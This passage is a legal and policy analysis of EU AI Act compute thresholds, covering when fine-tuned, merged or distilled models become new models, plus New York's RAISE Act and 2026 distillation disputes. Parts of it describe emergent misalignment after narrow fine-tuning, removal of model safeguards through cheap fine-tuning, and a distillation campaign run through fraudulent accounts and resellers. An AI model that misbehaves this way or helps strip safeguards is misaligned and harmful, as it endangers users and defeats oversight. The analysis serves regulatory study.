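The Commission compares a model with others at the time of notification because the standard of "the most advanced models" changes over time. GPT-4, for which Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, was among the most advanced models in 2023. A new model with the same compute and abilities would meet the presumption today, but its provider would have a good argument for rebutting it.

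Article 52 has no reassessment procedure for a model that was advanced when its provider notified the European Commission but has since fallen behind. It allows a provider to submit arguments "with its notification", and providers of designated models can request reassessment after six months. For other models, the Commission has indicated only that its decisions on rebuttals may set conditions for a future reassessment.

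Comparing models in this way also means that a model's legal class can change when the danger it is supposed to track has not. A model that can help someone carry out a serious cyberattack can still do so after a competitor releases a better one.

### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. According to the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), these include the number of users, scalability and access to tools. The Commission's later guidance adds that a model's autonomy can be decisive.

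ESM3, a model that designs proteins, is a hard case for this power. Its training used about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate it anyway, partly because of the type of inputs and outputs it handles. But only a general-purpose model can belong to the systemic-risk class, and ESM3 does not generate language, images or video, so it would first have to qualify through the exception for unusually general models. The Commission's weather model, also trained on 10^24 FLOP, did not qualify. A protein model could be far more dangerous in the wrong hands, but that would not make it more general.

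Designation matters more than the wording of the Act suggests. Under Article 51(1), a model with high-impact capabilities belongs to the class whatever its training compute, since exceeding 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has those capabilities. But the European Commission does not expect providers below that figure to notify it or comply with the extra duties unless it has designated their model. In practice, a highly capable model trained with little compute stays outside the class until the Commission designates it.

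### Whether 10^25 is out of date

Very few models used to exceed the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) found that, as of July 2024, Inflection-2 was the only model available in the EU that had officially been reported above it, though estimates put a few others above it too, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. A list that Epoch AI compiled around mid-2025 has 33 models above the threshold and 22 more that might exceed it, so the 2026 total is at least 33. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that between 103 and 306 models would exceed it by the end of 2028, with a median of 165.

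These counts don't directly give the number of regulated models, because some models may never reach the EU market and many developers don't publish their training compute. Inflection, for example, said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI instead listed Inflection-2.5 at 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP because it outperformed Inflection-2.

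In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal Commission note that made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year. By April, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). Bertuzzi expected tens of models to cross it within months and noted that the Commission had not committed to a change. After the July 2026 amendment, the threshold was still 10^25, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as of 27 July.

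The case for raising the threshold is that the most advanced models now far exceed it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the doubling time for frontier training compute at about six months, which amounts to a 64-fold increase in three years. It also cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. That would shrink the class sharply, since only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 exceed 10^26 among the models on Epoch AI's list with a numerical estimate, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative.

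Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower the threshold rather than raise it, because developers need less compute to reach the same capabilities as training methods improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the amount falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, capabilities that once took 10^25 FLOP would take about 1.1 × 10^24 two years later. If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP was dangerous enough to regulate, a fixed threshold at that level would soon exclude new models that are just as dangerous, and a higher threshold would exclude more of them.

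Article 51(3) gives some support to both sides. It lists algorithmic improvements among the reasons for an update, but the update is meant to "reflect the state of the art". Since Article 3(64) compares models with the most advanced ones, the Act's wording fits a higher threshold better. Covering a fixed level of danger would have required a different definition.

Leaving the figure unchanged also causes problems. Providers of mid-range models can use the rebuttal procedure, but each one has to notify the Commission, assemble evidence and comply while it waits. That was manageable with a handful of models, but with more than a hundred, the Commission would spend much of its time on models it did not intend to regulate so strictly.

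### What training compute captures and what it misses

Training compute is a useful measure because developers reserve chips and plan large training runs in advance, so they can know which category a model will fall into before they train it. Benchmarks can confirm the model's abilities only after training. A company can also calculate compute from its own records, without an outside laboratory or an agreed set of tests.

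Training compute is a fairly rough guide to ability, though. When Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of models whose compute is known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. DeepSeek-V2 used 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, but the estimate from its scores was 4.6 × 10^24, so it performed like a typical model with more than four times its compute.

Compute used after training is a larger omission. *Inference* means running a trained model to produce answers. A developer can improve the answers without adding to the training total by letting the model write out long chains of reasoning or by generating many attempts and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed existing compute thresholds, including the American figure of 10^26 in a now-revoked executive order, and found none that attaches a duty to inference. It also cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who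 identified four ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying below a training threshold: using inference heavily, fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding a model that is already trained.

Epoch AI judged, for example, that OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP because of their size, although they use extra computation on each answer. If such a model matched the most advanced ones, the Commission could designate it under Annex XIII. But according to the internal note that LexisNexis described, work on the criteria for systemic risk was among the items the Commission had "de-prioritised" for 2026.

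## When a fine-tuned model becomes a new model

The recruitment firm changed its downloaded model by training it on CVs, but it may or may not have created a new one. Recital 97 of the AI Act says that general-purpose models "may be further modified or fine-tuned into new models", but the Act never specifies how much change that takes. The Act's test for changes to high-risk systems, "substantial modification", is little help. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test depends partly on a system's intended purpose, which general-purpose models lack.

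### The Commission's test

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 filled the gap. Under them, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission compares this with EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after "important changes or overhauls".

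Companies cannot easily measure any of these three properties, so the guidelines add an indicative criterion based on compute:

1. Find or estimate the training compute of the original model.
2. Divide it by three.
3. Compare the result with the compute used for the modification. If the modification used more, the modifier should count as a provider.
4. If the modifier cannot be expected to know the original figure and cannot estimate it, use a fixed threshold instead. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it does not.

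The two fixed figures are one third of the thresholds that define each class of model, 10^25 and 10^23 FLOP.

A modifier above the threshold has limited duties if the model is an ordinary general-purpose one. Its technical documentation needs to cover only the modification, and its copyright policy and public summary of training content need to cover only the new data. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

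The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the extra duties for models with systemic risk. The guidelines do not limit these duties to the part the modifier changed.

### The arithmetic

Suppose the recruitment firm's base model has 70 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives its training compute:

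C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The firm would become a provider if its fine-tuning used more than one third of this compute, or 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The table shows how different amounts of fine-tuning compare with that threshold, assuming that the firm retrains every parameter, passes over the data once and uses CVs of about 1,000 tokens each.

| Training data | Compute | Share of the threshold |
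|---|---|---|
| 10,000 short examples (5 million tokens) | 2.1 × 10^18 FLOP | One millionth |
| 1 million CVs (1 billion tokens) | 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP | 1/5,000 |
| 100 million CVs (100 billion tokens) | 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 1/50 |
| 5 billion CVs (5 trillion tokens) | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP | All of it |

To reach the threshold, the firm would need a CV from more than half the people in the world. It could instead train on the same million CVs 5,000 times, because the formula counts repeated data in full, but this would probably ruin the model.

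A low-rank adapter reduces the compute by less than its small size suggests. Training still runs every token through the whole model and passes corrections back through it. It skips only the calculation of changes to the frozen parameters, so it needs about four operations per parameter for each token instead of six. Training on one billion tokens would then take about 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP.

If a modifier retrains all of a model's parameters, the number of parameters appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out:

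6 × P × D(new) > ⅓ × 6 × P × D(original), so D(new) > ⅓ × D(original)

For this kind of fine-tuning, the criterion therefore depends only on the amount of data. The European Commission wanted a relative threshold so that it would treat large and small models equally, and it does. But reaching the threshold takes more new data if the original model was trained on more data. In the guidelines' annex, Model A was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens and Model C on 36 trillion. Somebody modifying Model C would need about eleven times as much new data to become a provider as somebody modifying Model A, although Model C has less than a sixth as many parameters.

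The Commission's wider count of compute, which includes generating artificial training data, applies only to models with systemic risk. For other models, it counts only operations that contribute directly to changing the parameters. A developer that modifies a model and uses more compute to generate examples than to train on them could therefore get two very different totals for the same work, depending on which count applies.

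### When the original compute is unknown

The fixed thresholds are, oddly, much lower for modifiers of the largest models who lack information about the original model's compute. If the original model used 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the modifier knows this, its threshold is about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. If it does not know and cannot estimate the figure, its threshold is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, fifty times lower.

Suppose two companies each use 10^25 FLOP to modify this model in the same way, but only one knows how much compute went into training the original. That company has used the equivalent of 2% of the original compute, so it has no duties as a model provider. The other has used three times its threshold, so it must comply with all the duties for systemic risk.

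The effect is similar for ordinary models. If the recruitment firm could not estimate the compute used to train its 70-billion-parameter model, its threshold would fall from 2.1 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and it would become a provider after fine-tuning on about 79 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion. Not knowing the compute can also raise the threshold. If the Commission designated a model trained with only 10^24 FLOP as having systemic risk, the threshold would be ten times higher for a modifier that did not know the compute than for one that did.

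The fixed figures seem to be left over from the April 2025 draft. The legal news service Out-Law described the draft's threshold for models with systemic risk as a third of 10^25 FLOP, with no reference to the original model's training compute. The final guidelines made the threshold relative to that compute and kept the old figure for modifiers who lack this information. If the Commission raised the 10^25 threshold, the old figure would rise with it.

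The original provider holds the compute figure, so a low default is not a useful incentive for modifiers to disclose it. According to the European Commission's guidance, providers must document the compute they used and give this information to the AI Office on request, but the guidance does not list compute among the information they must give to downstream companies. An original provider that keeps the figure secret can therefore leave its customers with a lower threshold without facing any consequence itself.

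This problem is mostly theoretical for now. Out-Law reported that the AI Office assumed no existing modification would reach even the draft's threshold for systemic risk.

### Later versions from the original provider

The one-third criterion does not apply to the original provider. In the guidelines, the European Commission treats a model as beginning with its large pre-training run, the main training that builds its general abilities. Any later development by the provider, or on its behalf, is part of the same model, however much it changes the model and whether it happens before or after release.

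*The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2025) cites an estimate that training after the pre-training run may have accounted for 40% of the total compute of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. That is two thirds of the compute used for pre-training, or twice the threshold for a downstream modifier. Another company that did the same work on a finished OpenAI model would have become the provider of the result, but because OpenAI did the work itself, it was developing one model.

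The April draft treated the two cases more alike. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a provider would have created a distinct model by modifying its own model with more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. The developer of the 70-billion-parameter model would have reached that threshold after fine-tuning on roughly eight billion tokens. Developers that update their models every few weeks would have produced many legally separate models, each with its own paperwork. Under the final rule, they keep one set of documents up to date.

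Treating all versions as one model also has a disadvantage for the provider, because the compute of every version adds up. A provider that trained a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and later used another 2.5 × 10^24 to improve it would reach 1.05 × 10^25. It would then have to notify the Commission that the model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The provider cannot restart the count by renaming the new version.

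The rule also affects deadlines, because the grace period until August 2027 for models released before 2 August 2025 covers a model's whole life. A provider could therefore release a much-improved version in 2026 and still use the later deadline if it built that version from the same pre-training run. A downstream modifier that crosses the one-third threshold probably cannot use the later deadline, because it becomes the provider of a modified model that was not on the market before 2 August 2025. *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), by the law firm Clifford Chance, found that the guidelines only partly explain how modifications affect the grace period.

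### Fine-tuning through an API

These rules depend on knowing who modified the model, which is much less clear when a customer fine-tunes a provider's model through an API. The customer uploads examples and chooses some settings, and the provider's computers do the training. The provider then hosts the altered model, or an adapter for it, and the customer sends requests to it without receiving the parameters.

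The European Commission says in a footnote to the guidelines that the answer depends on the case and that control over the model's weights may be an important factor. That factor points towards the original provider, which stores the weights and can delete them. But the customer selected the data and decided what the model should learn, and the provider may never have looked at it.

If the original provider counts as the modifier, the customer's version is part of the original model's lifecycle. The provider would then have to account for the customer's data in its documentation and copyright policy, and perhaps in its public summary of training content. A provider with thousands of customers would find this difficult, especially if their data is confidential. If the customer counts as the modifier, the one-third criterion applies, and almost no customer would meet it.

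The recruitment firm could therefore train the same model on the same CVs with different legal results, depending on how it accesses the model. If it downloads the model, nobody has to include the CVs in a summary, but if it uses an API, the original provider might have to. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, suggests ways for providers and licensees to divide responsibility by contract. The parties can agree on who pays for compliance and who supplies the information, but their contract cannot bind the Commission.

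### Modifications that add up

The guidelines do not explain how to count repeated modifications. If the recruitment firm retrained its model every quarter, using 10% of the original compute each time, it would have used 40% after a year. The firm would be a provider if the four rounds counted as one modification, but not if each round counted separately.

A chain of companies raises the same problem. Suppose three companies modify a model in turn, each adding 30% to the total training compute so far. The final total is 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2 times the original, so more than half of the training compute came from the modifiers. If each company compares its work with the version it received, none of them is a provider.

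Another gap exists just below the threshold for systemic risk. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and a second company adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is above 10^25, but the addition is less than a third of the original. Hacker and Holweg describe a rule in the April draft that would have made the second company a provider because it took the total over the threshold. They supported the rule as a way to stop companies from avoiding the systemic-risk duties by splitting development between them. The July guidelines have no such rule for downstream modifiers. This narrow gap affects only original models between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

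### Small modifications with large effects

The strongest evidence against the one-third criterion is that a little fine-tuning can greatly change a model's behaviour. Hacker and Holweg cite research on "emergent misalignment", in which fine-tuning on a small, narrow set of examples makes a model behave badly in ways its developers did not expect, including on unrelated tasks. They also cite attacks in which a small amount of malicious data has major effects. They conclude that no rule based only on the size of the data set or the number of changed parameters can reliably separate harmless modifications from dangerous ones.

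Fine-tuning on 10,000 short examples, the first row of the table above, would use a millionth of the compute needed to make the firm a provider. Lowering the threshold would not solve this. If the threshold were 1% of the original model's training compute instead of a third, the firm would still be about 30,000 times below it, while many companies doing harmless work on large data sets would become providers.

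Some modifications involve almost no training compute. Quantisation, for example, stores a model's parameters with less numerical precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, but it can make the model less capable. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that neither compute nor data is a suitable measure of quantisation. They also note that removing skills or knowledge from a model is much easier than adding them. Compute is therefore a better guide to how much a modifier has improved a model than to how much they have removed from it, which can include safeguards.

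These findings also weaken one of the European Commission's arguments. The Commission justifies the threshold for models with systemic risk partly by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how modifications this large will change the risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues knew of no technique for calculating in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model's behaviour, and they doubted that one would appear soon.

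Hacker and Holweg give the example of a company that fine-tunes a model with systemic risk on hate speech to make a chatbot. If the company is not a model provider, it does not have to assess the new risks. The original provider did not do the fine-tuning and may not know about it. The chatbot is not a high-risk system, so the Act's rules for such systems do not apply. Nobody then has to put the fine-tuned model through the safety evaluations that the Act requires for the original.

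### Measuring the change in behaviour

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring the change in behaviour directly. Their report for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, is part of a series that informed the guidelines, according to the European Commission (2025).

Their preferred method gives each model a score in four broad areas of ability, such as comprehension and quantitative reasoning. It then adds up the differences between the original and the modified model:

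d = |o₁ − m₁| + |o₂ − m₂| + |o₃ − m₃| + |o₄ − m₄|

Here o and m are the scores of the original and modified models. If the original scores 3, 4, 2 and 5 and the modified model scores 3, 5, 2 and 4, the distance is 2. The modified model could count as new if the distance exceeds some threshold. Pacchiardi and colleagues chose this formula partly because successive changes add up if they affect different abilities or move the same ability in the same direction. The formula would therefore handle many chains of small modifications better than the one-third criterion.

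Their other method compares the two models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so the method adjusts for the agreement that one would expect from independent models of the same accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the expected agreement is 0.6 and the observed agreement is 0.8, the similarity score is 0.5. A score of 1 means the models always give the same answers with full confidence, and 0 means they agree no more than independent models would. The score depends heavily on the choice of questions.

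Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the ability scores because breadth of ability is what makes a model general-purpose. They acknowledge a serious weakness in this choice, which is that a model's tendencies, and therefore its risks, can change while its abilities stay the same. A model that has lost its safeguards may score the same as before in comprehension and reasoning. Comparing answers could detect the change if the questions included dangerous requests, but a regulator would have to know which ones to include. They suggest adding tendencies to the scores but leave this for future work.

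The report sets no threshold for either method because it treats this as a policy decision. It also treats compute as a possible substitute for testing, but only if experiments show that compute predicts changes in behaviour. It proposes applying one type of modification at different strengths to several models, measuring how the scores change, and setting a compute threshold if the scores track compute closely enough. The Commission's guidelines base their figure of one third on an "expectation" that such a large modification will significantly change the model, not on an experiment like this.

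### Scanning for consequences

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third compute threshold but add a "consequence scan", a structured review of what could go wrong. They adapt it from failure mode and effects analysis, a method engineers use to rank possible failures by how severe, likely and detectable they are. A modifier would normally become a provider if it crossed the threshold or if the scan found major new risks.

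They sort common modifications by how this test would usually classify them:

| Modification | Usual result | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting a document database | Insubstantial | Documents with catastrophic potential, such as nuclear secrets |
| Writing a system prompt | Insubstantial | Instructions to produce hate speech or deceive users |
| Light fine-tuning | Insubstantial | Biased or extreme training data |
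| Fine-tuning on large data sets or for a new field | Substantial | Extensive evidence that the risks are unchanged |
| Reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback | Substantial | Tests showing that the risks are unchanged |
| Removing safeguards by changing parameters | Substantial | – |

Hacker and Holweg warn that fine-tuning on skewed demographic data can introduce discrimination even when the data set is small, so the recruitment firm would have to look closely at its CVs. Under their test, the firm might become a model provider even though it is far below the compute threshold.

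The scan would catch the hate-speech chatbot, because the danger is obvious from the training data. It would be less reliable at detecting emergent misalignment, which is dangerous because developers do not expect it. Full testing of every fine-tuned model would catch more of these cases, but Hacker and Holweg reject it as too burdensome for small companies.

The first two rows of the table are also hard to reconcile with the Act's separation of models and systems. A database or a prompt leaves the parameters unchanged, so under Sun and colleagues' test there is no modified model to provide. Hacker and Holweg accept that most problems with databases arise in the system, and would make exceptions only for extreme cases. Those cases would fit better under the rules for systems, even if this meant extending the high-risk list.

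Regulators could also give more duties to the original developer. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) discusses requiring original developers to limit how much compute customers can use for fine-tuning, to prevent fine-tuning that would weaken safeguards, or to refuse access to customers who have broken the rules before. These requirements could work well for fine-tuning through an API, where the developer controls the training, but they would do little once anyone can download the model's parameters.

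### The Commission's reasons

The European Commission set a high threshold mainly so that companies could build on existing models without excessive regulation. According to its guidance, modifiers should become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The duties also have to be useful enough to justify imposing them. A modification that uses a third of the original compute probably involves enough new data to make a copyright policy and a training summary useful, but the public would learn little from a summary of a few thousand examples.

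The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". That is reasonable if companies continue to spend more on training after the pre-training run, as the estimate for o1 suggests. A compute threshold is also easy to apply, while the alternatives require tests or expert judgment that companies may not have.

These are good reasons for a high threshold on documentation and copyright duties, where the amount of new data matters, but they are weaker for systemic-risk duties, because a modifier can do the most harm with very little compute. The Commission could use a separate criterion for systemic-risk duties, such as whether a modification removes safeguards, and keep the one-third threshold for the rest.

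The guidelines may already cover modifications that use little compute but change a model significantly. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, emphasises that the compute figure is only indicative and that the overarching test is whether the model has changed significantly. Under that test, a company that strips the safeguards from a model with systemic risk could become its provider after training on a few million tokens. But the Commission's own guidance describes the exceptional circumstances in which a modifier becomes a provider as "specifically" those in which the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. On that reading, the same company would have no duties as a model provider.

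## Merged and distilled models: what counts as the parent

A fine-tuned model has one obvious parent, but a merged model has at least two, and a distilled model learns from a parent without necessarily sharing any of its parameters. The European Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that distillation, merging and quantisation make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

Treating later versions of a model as the same model works well when one company develops them all. But a merge of two separately trained models has two pre-training runs, and the parents may belong to different companies. The guidelines deal with such cases mainly in their annex, which sets rules on which computation to count.

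### What the annex counts

For ordinary general-purpose models, the annex counts only the computation that updates the parameters. The cumulative count for systemic risk covers, in principle, everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. It includes:

- the training of any weights that the developer merges into the model or uses as its starting point;
- the generation of synthetic (AI-written) data that is not publicly accessible, including samples that the developer discards.

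It leaves out:

- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- the training of a teacher used in distillation;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models, which grade another model's answers during training;
- evaluations, and experiments in generating data that fail and whose results the developer discards.

The rules on discarded data are hard to apply. A whole batch counts if the developer keeps even a few samples from it, but not if the developer rejects all of it as a failed experiment.

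The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. That is a good reason when a developer collects text from the web, but the exclusion also seems to cover data that the developer generated and then published. A company close to 10^25 FLOP might be able to lower its total by uploading its synthetic training data to a public repository.

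The guidelines give no reason for excluding the teacher's training, even though it contributes to what the student can do. One practical reason is that a student's developer often doesn't know how much computation the teacher used. Another is that counting the teacher's training would put every small student of a very large model above 10^25 FLOP, however limited its abilities.

### Averaging two models

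Suppose the recruitment firm downloads two models with 8 billion parameters each. Two other companies made them from the same base model, whose developer had trained it on 15 trillion tokens. One company trained its version on another 100 billion tokens of CVs and job advertisements. The other trained its version on another 6 trillion tokens of business and legal text. The formula C ≈ 6PD gives the following figures:

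- Shared base: 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP
- Later training of the CV model: 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP
- Later training of the business model: 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP

The firm now averages the two models. Each parameter takes two multiplications and one addition, so the whole merge takes about 2.4 × 10^10 FLOP. If the CV model is the original, the one-third threshold is about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, ten trillion times what the merge used.

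The result can change if the firm also has to count the computation behind the second parent:

| Original model | What counts as the modification | Share of the original's compute | Is the firm a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either | The averaging only | Almost 0% | No |
| CV model | All training behind the business model | 139% | Yes |
| Business model | All training behind the CV model | 72% | Yes |
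| CV model | The business model's later training | 40% | Yes |
| Business model | The CV model's later training | 0.5% | No |

The last two rows describe the same merge and count the shared base only once. The firm is a provider if the CV model is the original, but not if the business model is the original.

The guidelines do not specify which parent is the original or whether a shared base counts twice. Their rule on merged weights appears only in the cumulative count. The wording of the one-third criterion favours the firm, because it refers to the compute "used for the modification", and the other companies spent their compute on their own products. The firm's argument is weaker for models with systemic risk, because the guidelines define "training compute" for those models as the cumulative count, so the rule on merged weights might apply to the modification too.

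The AI Office has since published an FAQ that also covers modified models. CADE's summary, *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, mentions the level of modification and operational control as relevant factors, but no rule specific to merges.

When merged models share a base, counting the base's training compute once makes more sense than counting it for each model, since its developer trained it only once. Otherwise, a model made by averaging the weights of 14 lightly fine-tuned versions of the same 8-billion-parameter base could have a total above 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission would then presume that this small model was among the most advanced in the world.

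Merges can also exceed 10^25 FLOP without any double counting. If two companies each train a model from scratch with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, both models are below the threshold, but merging them gives a cumulative total of 1.2 × 10^25. If a third company merges them and only the compute used for averaging counts as its modification, the merged model is presumed to pose systemic risk but has no new provider who would have to notify the Commission. This case is unlikely for now, because merging works best between models that share a base.

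### Training a student

Suppose a start-up trains a student model with 8 billion parameters from scratch on 2 trillion tokens generated by a teacher model with 200 billion parameters. Training the teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Generating a token takes the teacher about two operations per parameter, compared with six per token in training.

| Work | Calculation | Compute | Counts towards 10^23? | Counts towards 10^25? |
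|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) | 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP | Yes | Yes |
| Generating the data | 2 × (200 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) | 8 × 10^23 FLOP | No | Yes, unless the data is public |
| Training the teacher | – | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | No | No |

For the first test, which indicates whether a model is general-purpose, the student's total is 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP, just below the threshold. This total excludes generating the data, which took more than eight times as much computation as training on it. The total for the systemic-risk test includes data generation and is about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, or 9% of that test's threshold. Training the teacher took about 520 times as much computation as training the student, but it counts toward neither total.

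Discarded samples could change the second result. If the start-up kept only one in 13 of the teacher's answers, generating the data would take 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP. The student would then exceed the systemic-risk threshold but stay below the much lower threshold for general-purpose models. Only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk, so the start-up would first have to work out whether its student was general-purpose despite its low training compute.

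The start-up may not be able to do these calculations. If it buys the teacher's answers through an API, it probably doesn't know how many parameters the teacher has, so it can't estimate the compute used to generate the data to within the 30% the Commission expects.

Some students also inherit weights from their teacher. A developer can remove layers from a large model and then use the large model's answers to train the smaller model that remains. Under the annex, the computation used to produce inherited weights counts, but the computation used to train a distillation teacher does not. In this case both are the same computation, and the guidelines do not specify which rule takes priority. If the rule on inherited weights applies in full, 5 × 10^25 FLOP count toward the student's total.

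### When the exception could catch the student

A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can still, "exceptionally", count as general-purpose because of its abilities, whether it learned them from a teacher model or from the web. If the start-up's student model can translate, summarise, answer legal questions and write code well, the Commission could treat it as general-purpose.

Recital 98 supports the same conclusion. The student has 8 billion parameters, eight times the number the recital mentions, and 2 trillion tokens is a large amount of data by most standards. Predicting the next word of a teacher's text is arguably still self-supervision.

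The word "exceptionally" suggests that the Commission expects few such cases. Distillation could make them common, since developers use it to get more ability out of a small model. A start-up whose student model performs well on many kinds of test would therefore take a risk by relying on the compute figure alone.

### Whether a student is a modified teacher

A student model that starts with random weights is hard to describe as a modification of its teacher, because the teacher remains unchanged and none of its parameters appear in the student. The more natural reading is that the start-up has developed a new model. On that reading, the one-third criterion doesn't apply, and the start-up is the model's provider if the model is general-purpose.

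If the start-up instead trains somebody else's open model on the teacher's answers, it has modified the open model, even if most of the new skills come from the teacher. If the open model is the 8-billion-parameter base from the merging example, a third of its training compute is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The same training run on 2 trillion tokens would use 40% of that amount, so the start-up would not become a provider under the compute criterion.

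A third case is a company distilling its own model. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques a provider may use to develop a single model, and it treats the provider's later work as part of that model. On this reading, a small student of a systemic-risk model might be part of that model. But the annex excludes the teacher's training "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", which suggests that the student's status should depend on its own compute. The company would have good reason to ask the AI Office before releasing the student as an ordinary model.

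### New York's distillation clause

New York briefly took a more direct approach. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a state law on the most advanced models, originally made some students "frontier models" because of their teachers. Under the text passed in June 2025, published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a model could qualify in either of two ways:

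1. Its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute.
2. Its developer produced it by "knowledge distillation" from a model of the first kind, at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

The start-up's student would not have qualified. Its teacher used only 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the required amount. Training the student would also have cost far too little, about $160,000 at $3 per chip-hour and the chip speed and utilisation that the Commission assumes for its Model H. On those assumptions, $5 million would buy about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 30 times the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models.

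The definition of knowledge distillation was also narrow. It covered "supervised learning" in which a larger model, or its output, helps train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. Outsiders often can't tell which of two models is larger, because many companies keep the sizes secret. Using a teacher to grade a student's answers in reinforcement learning might have fallen outside the definition. A model distilled from a student would also have been excluded, because a teacher had to qualify by its own training compute and cost.

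A bigger limitation was that the duties applied only to a "large developer", and a company had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models to qualify. A company that had spent $6 million on one distilled model would have had no duties. The clause would mainly have covered smaller models from existing large developers, and would have done little about a low-budget competitor that copied their work.

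Legislators removed both the distillation clause and the $100 million cost test from New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer. A student model trained with less than that is outside the definition, however capable its teacher is. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley.

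Hochul had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her criticism concerned the whole bill, and the amendment's main purpose was to align it with California's law. The new definition is easier to apply, but it no longer brings any model under the law on the basis of its parent.

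### The 2026 disputes over unauthorised distillation

While New York was removing its clause, American companies were accusing Chinese competitors of distilling their models without permission. In February 2026 OpenAI told members of a House of Representatives committee that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", according to Defense One (2026).

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published the same month, was more detailed. The company accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it described networks of resellers that spread requests across many accounts. It linked the accounts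 to the laboratories through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Although sixteen million exchanges is a lot of use, it provides little training data. If the average answer had 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, less than 2% of what the start-up's student model needed. The laboratories would have had to train their models mostly on other data and use Claude's answers for particular skills, such as coding and using software tools. If the model that wrote the answers had 200 billion parameters, generating them would have taken about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which would add very little to the AI Act's cumulative count.

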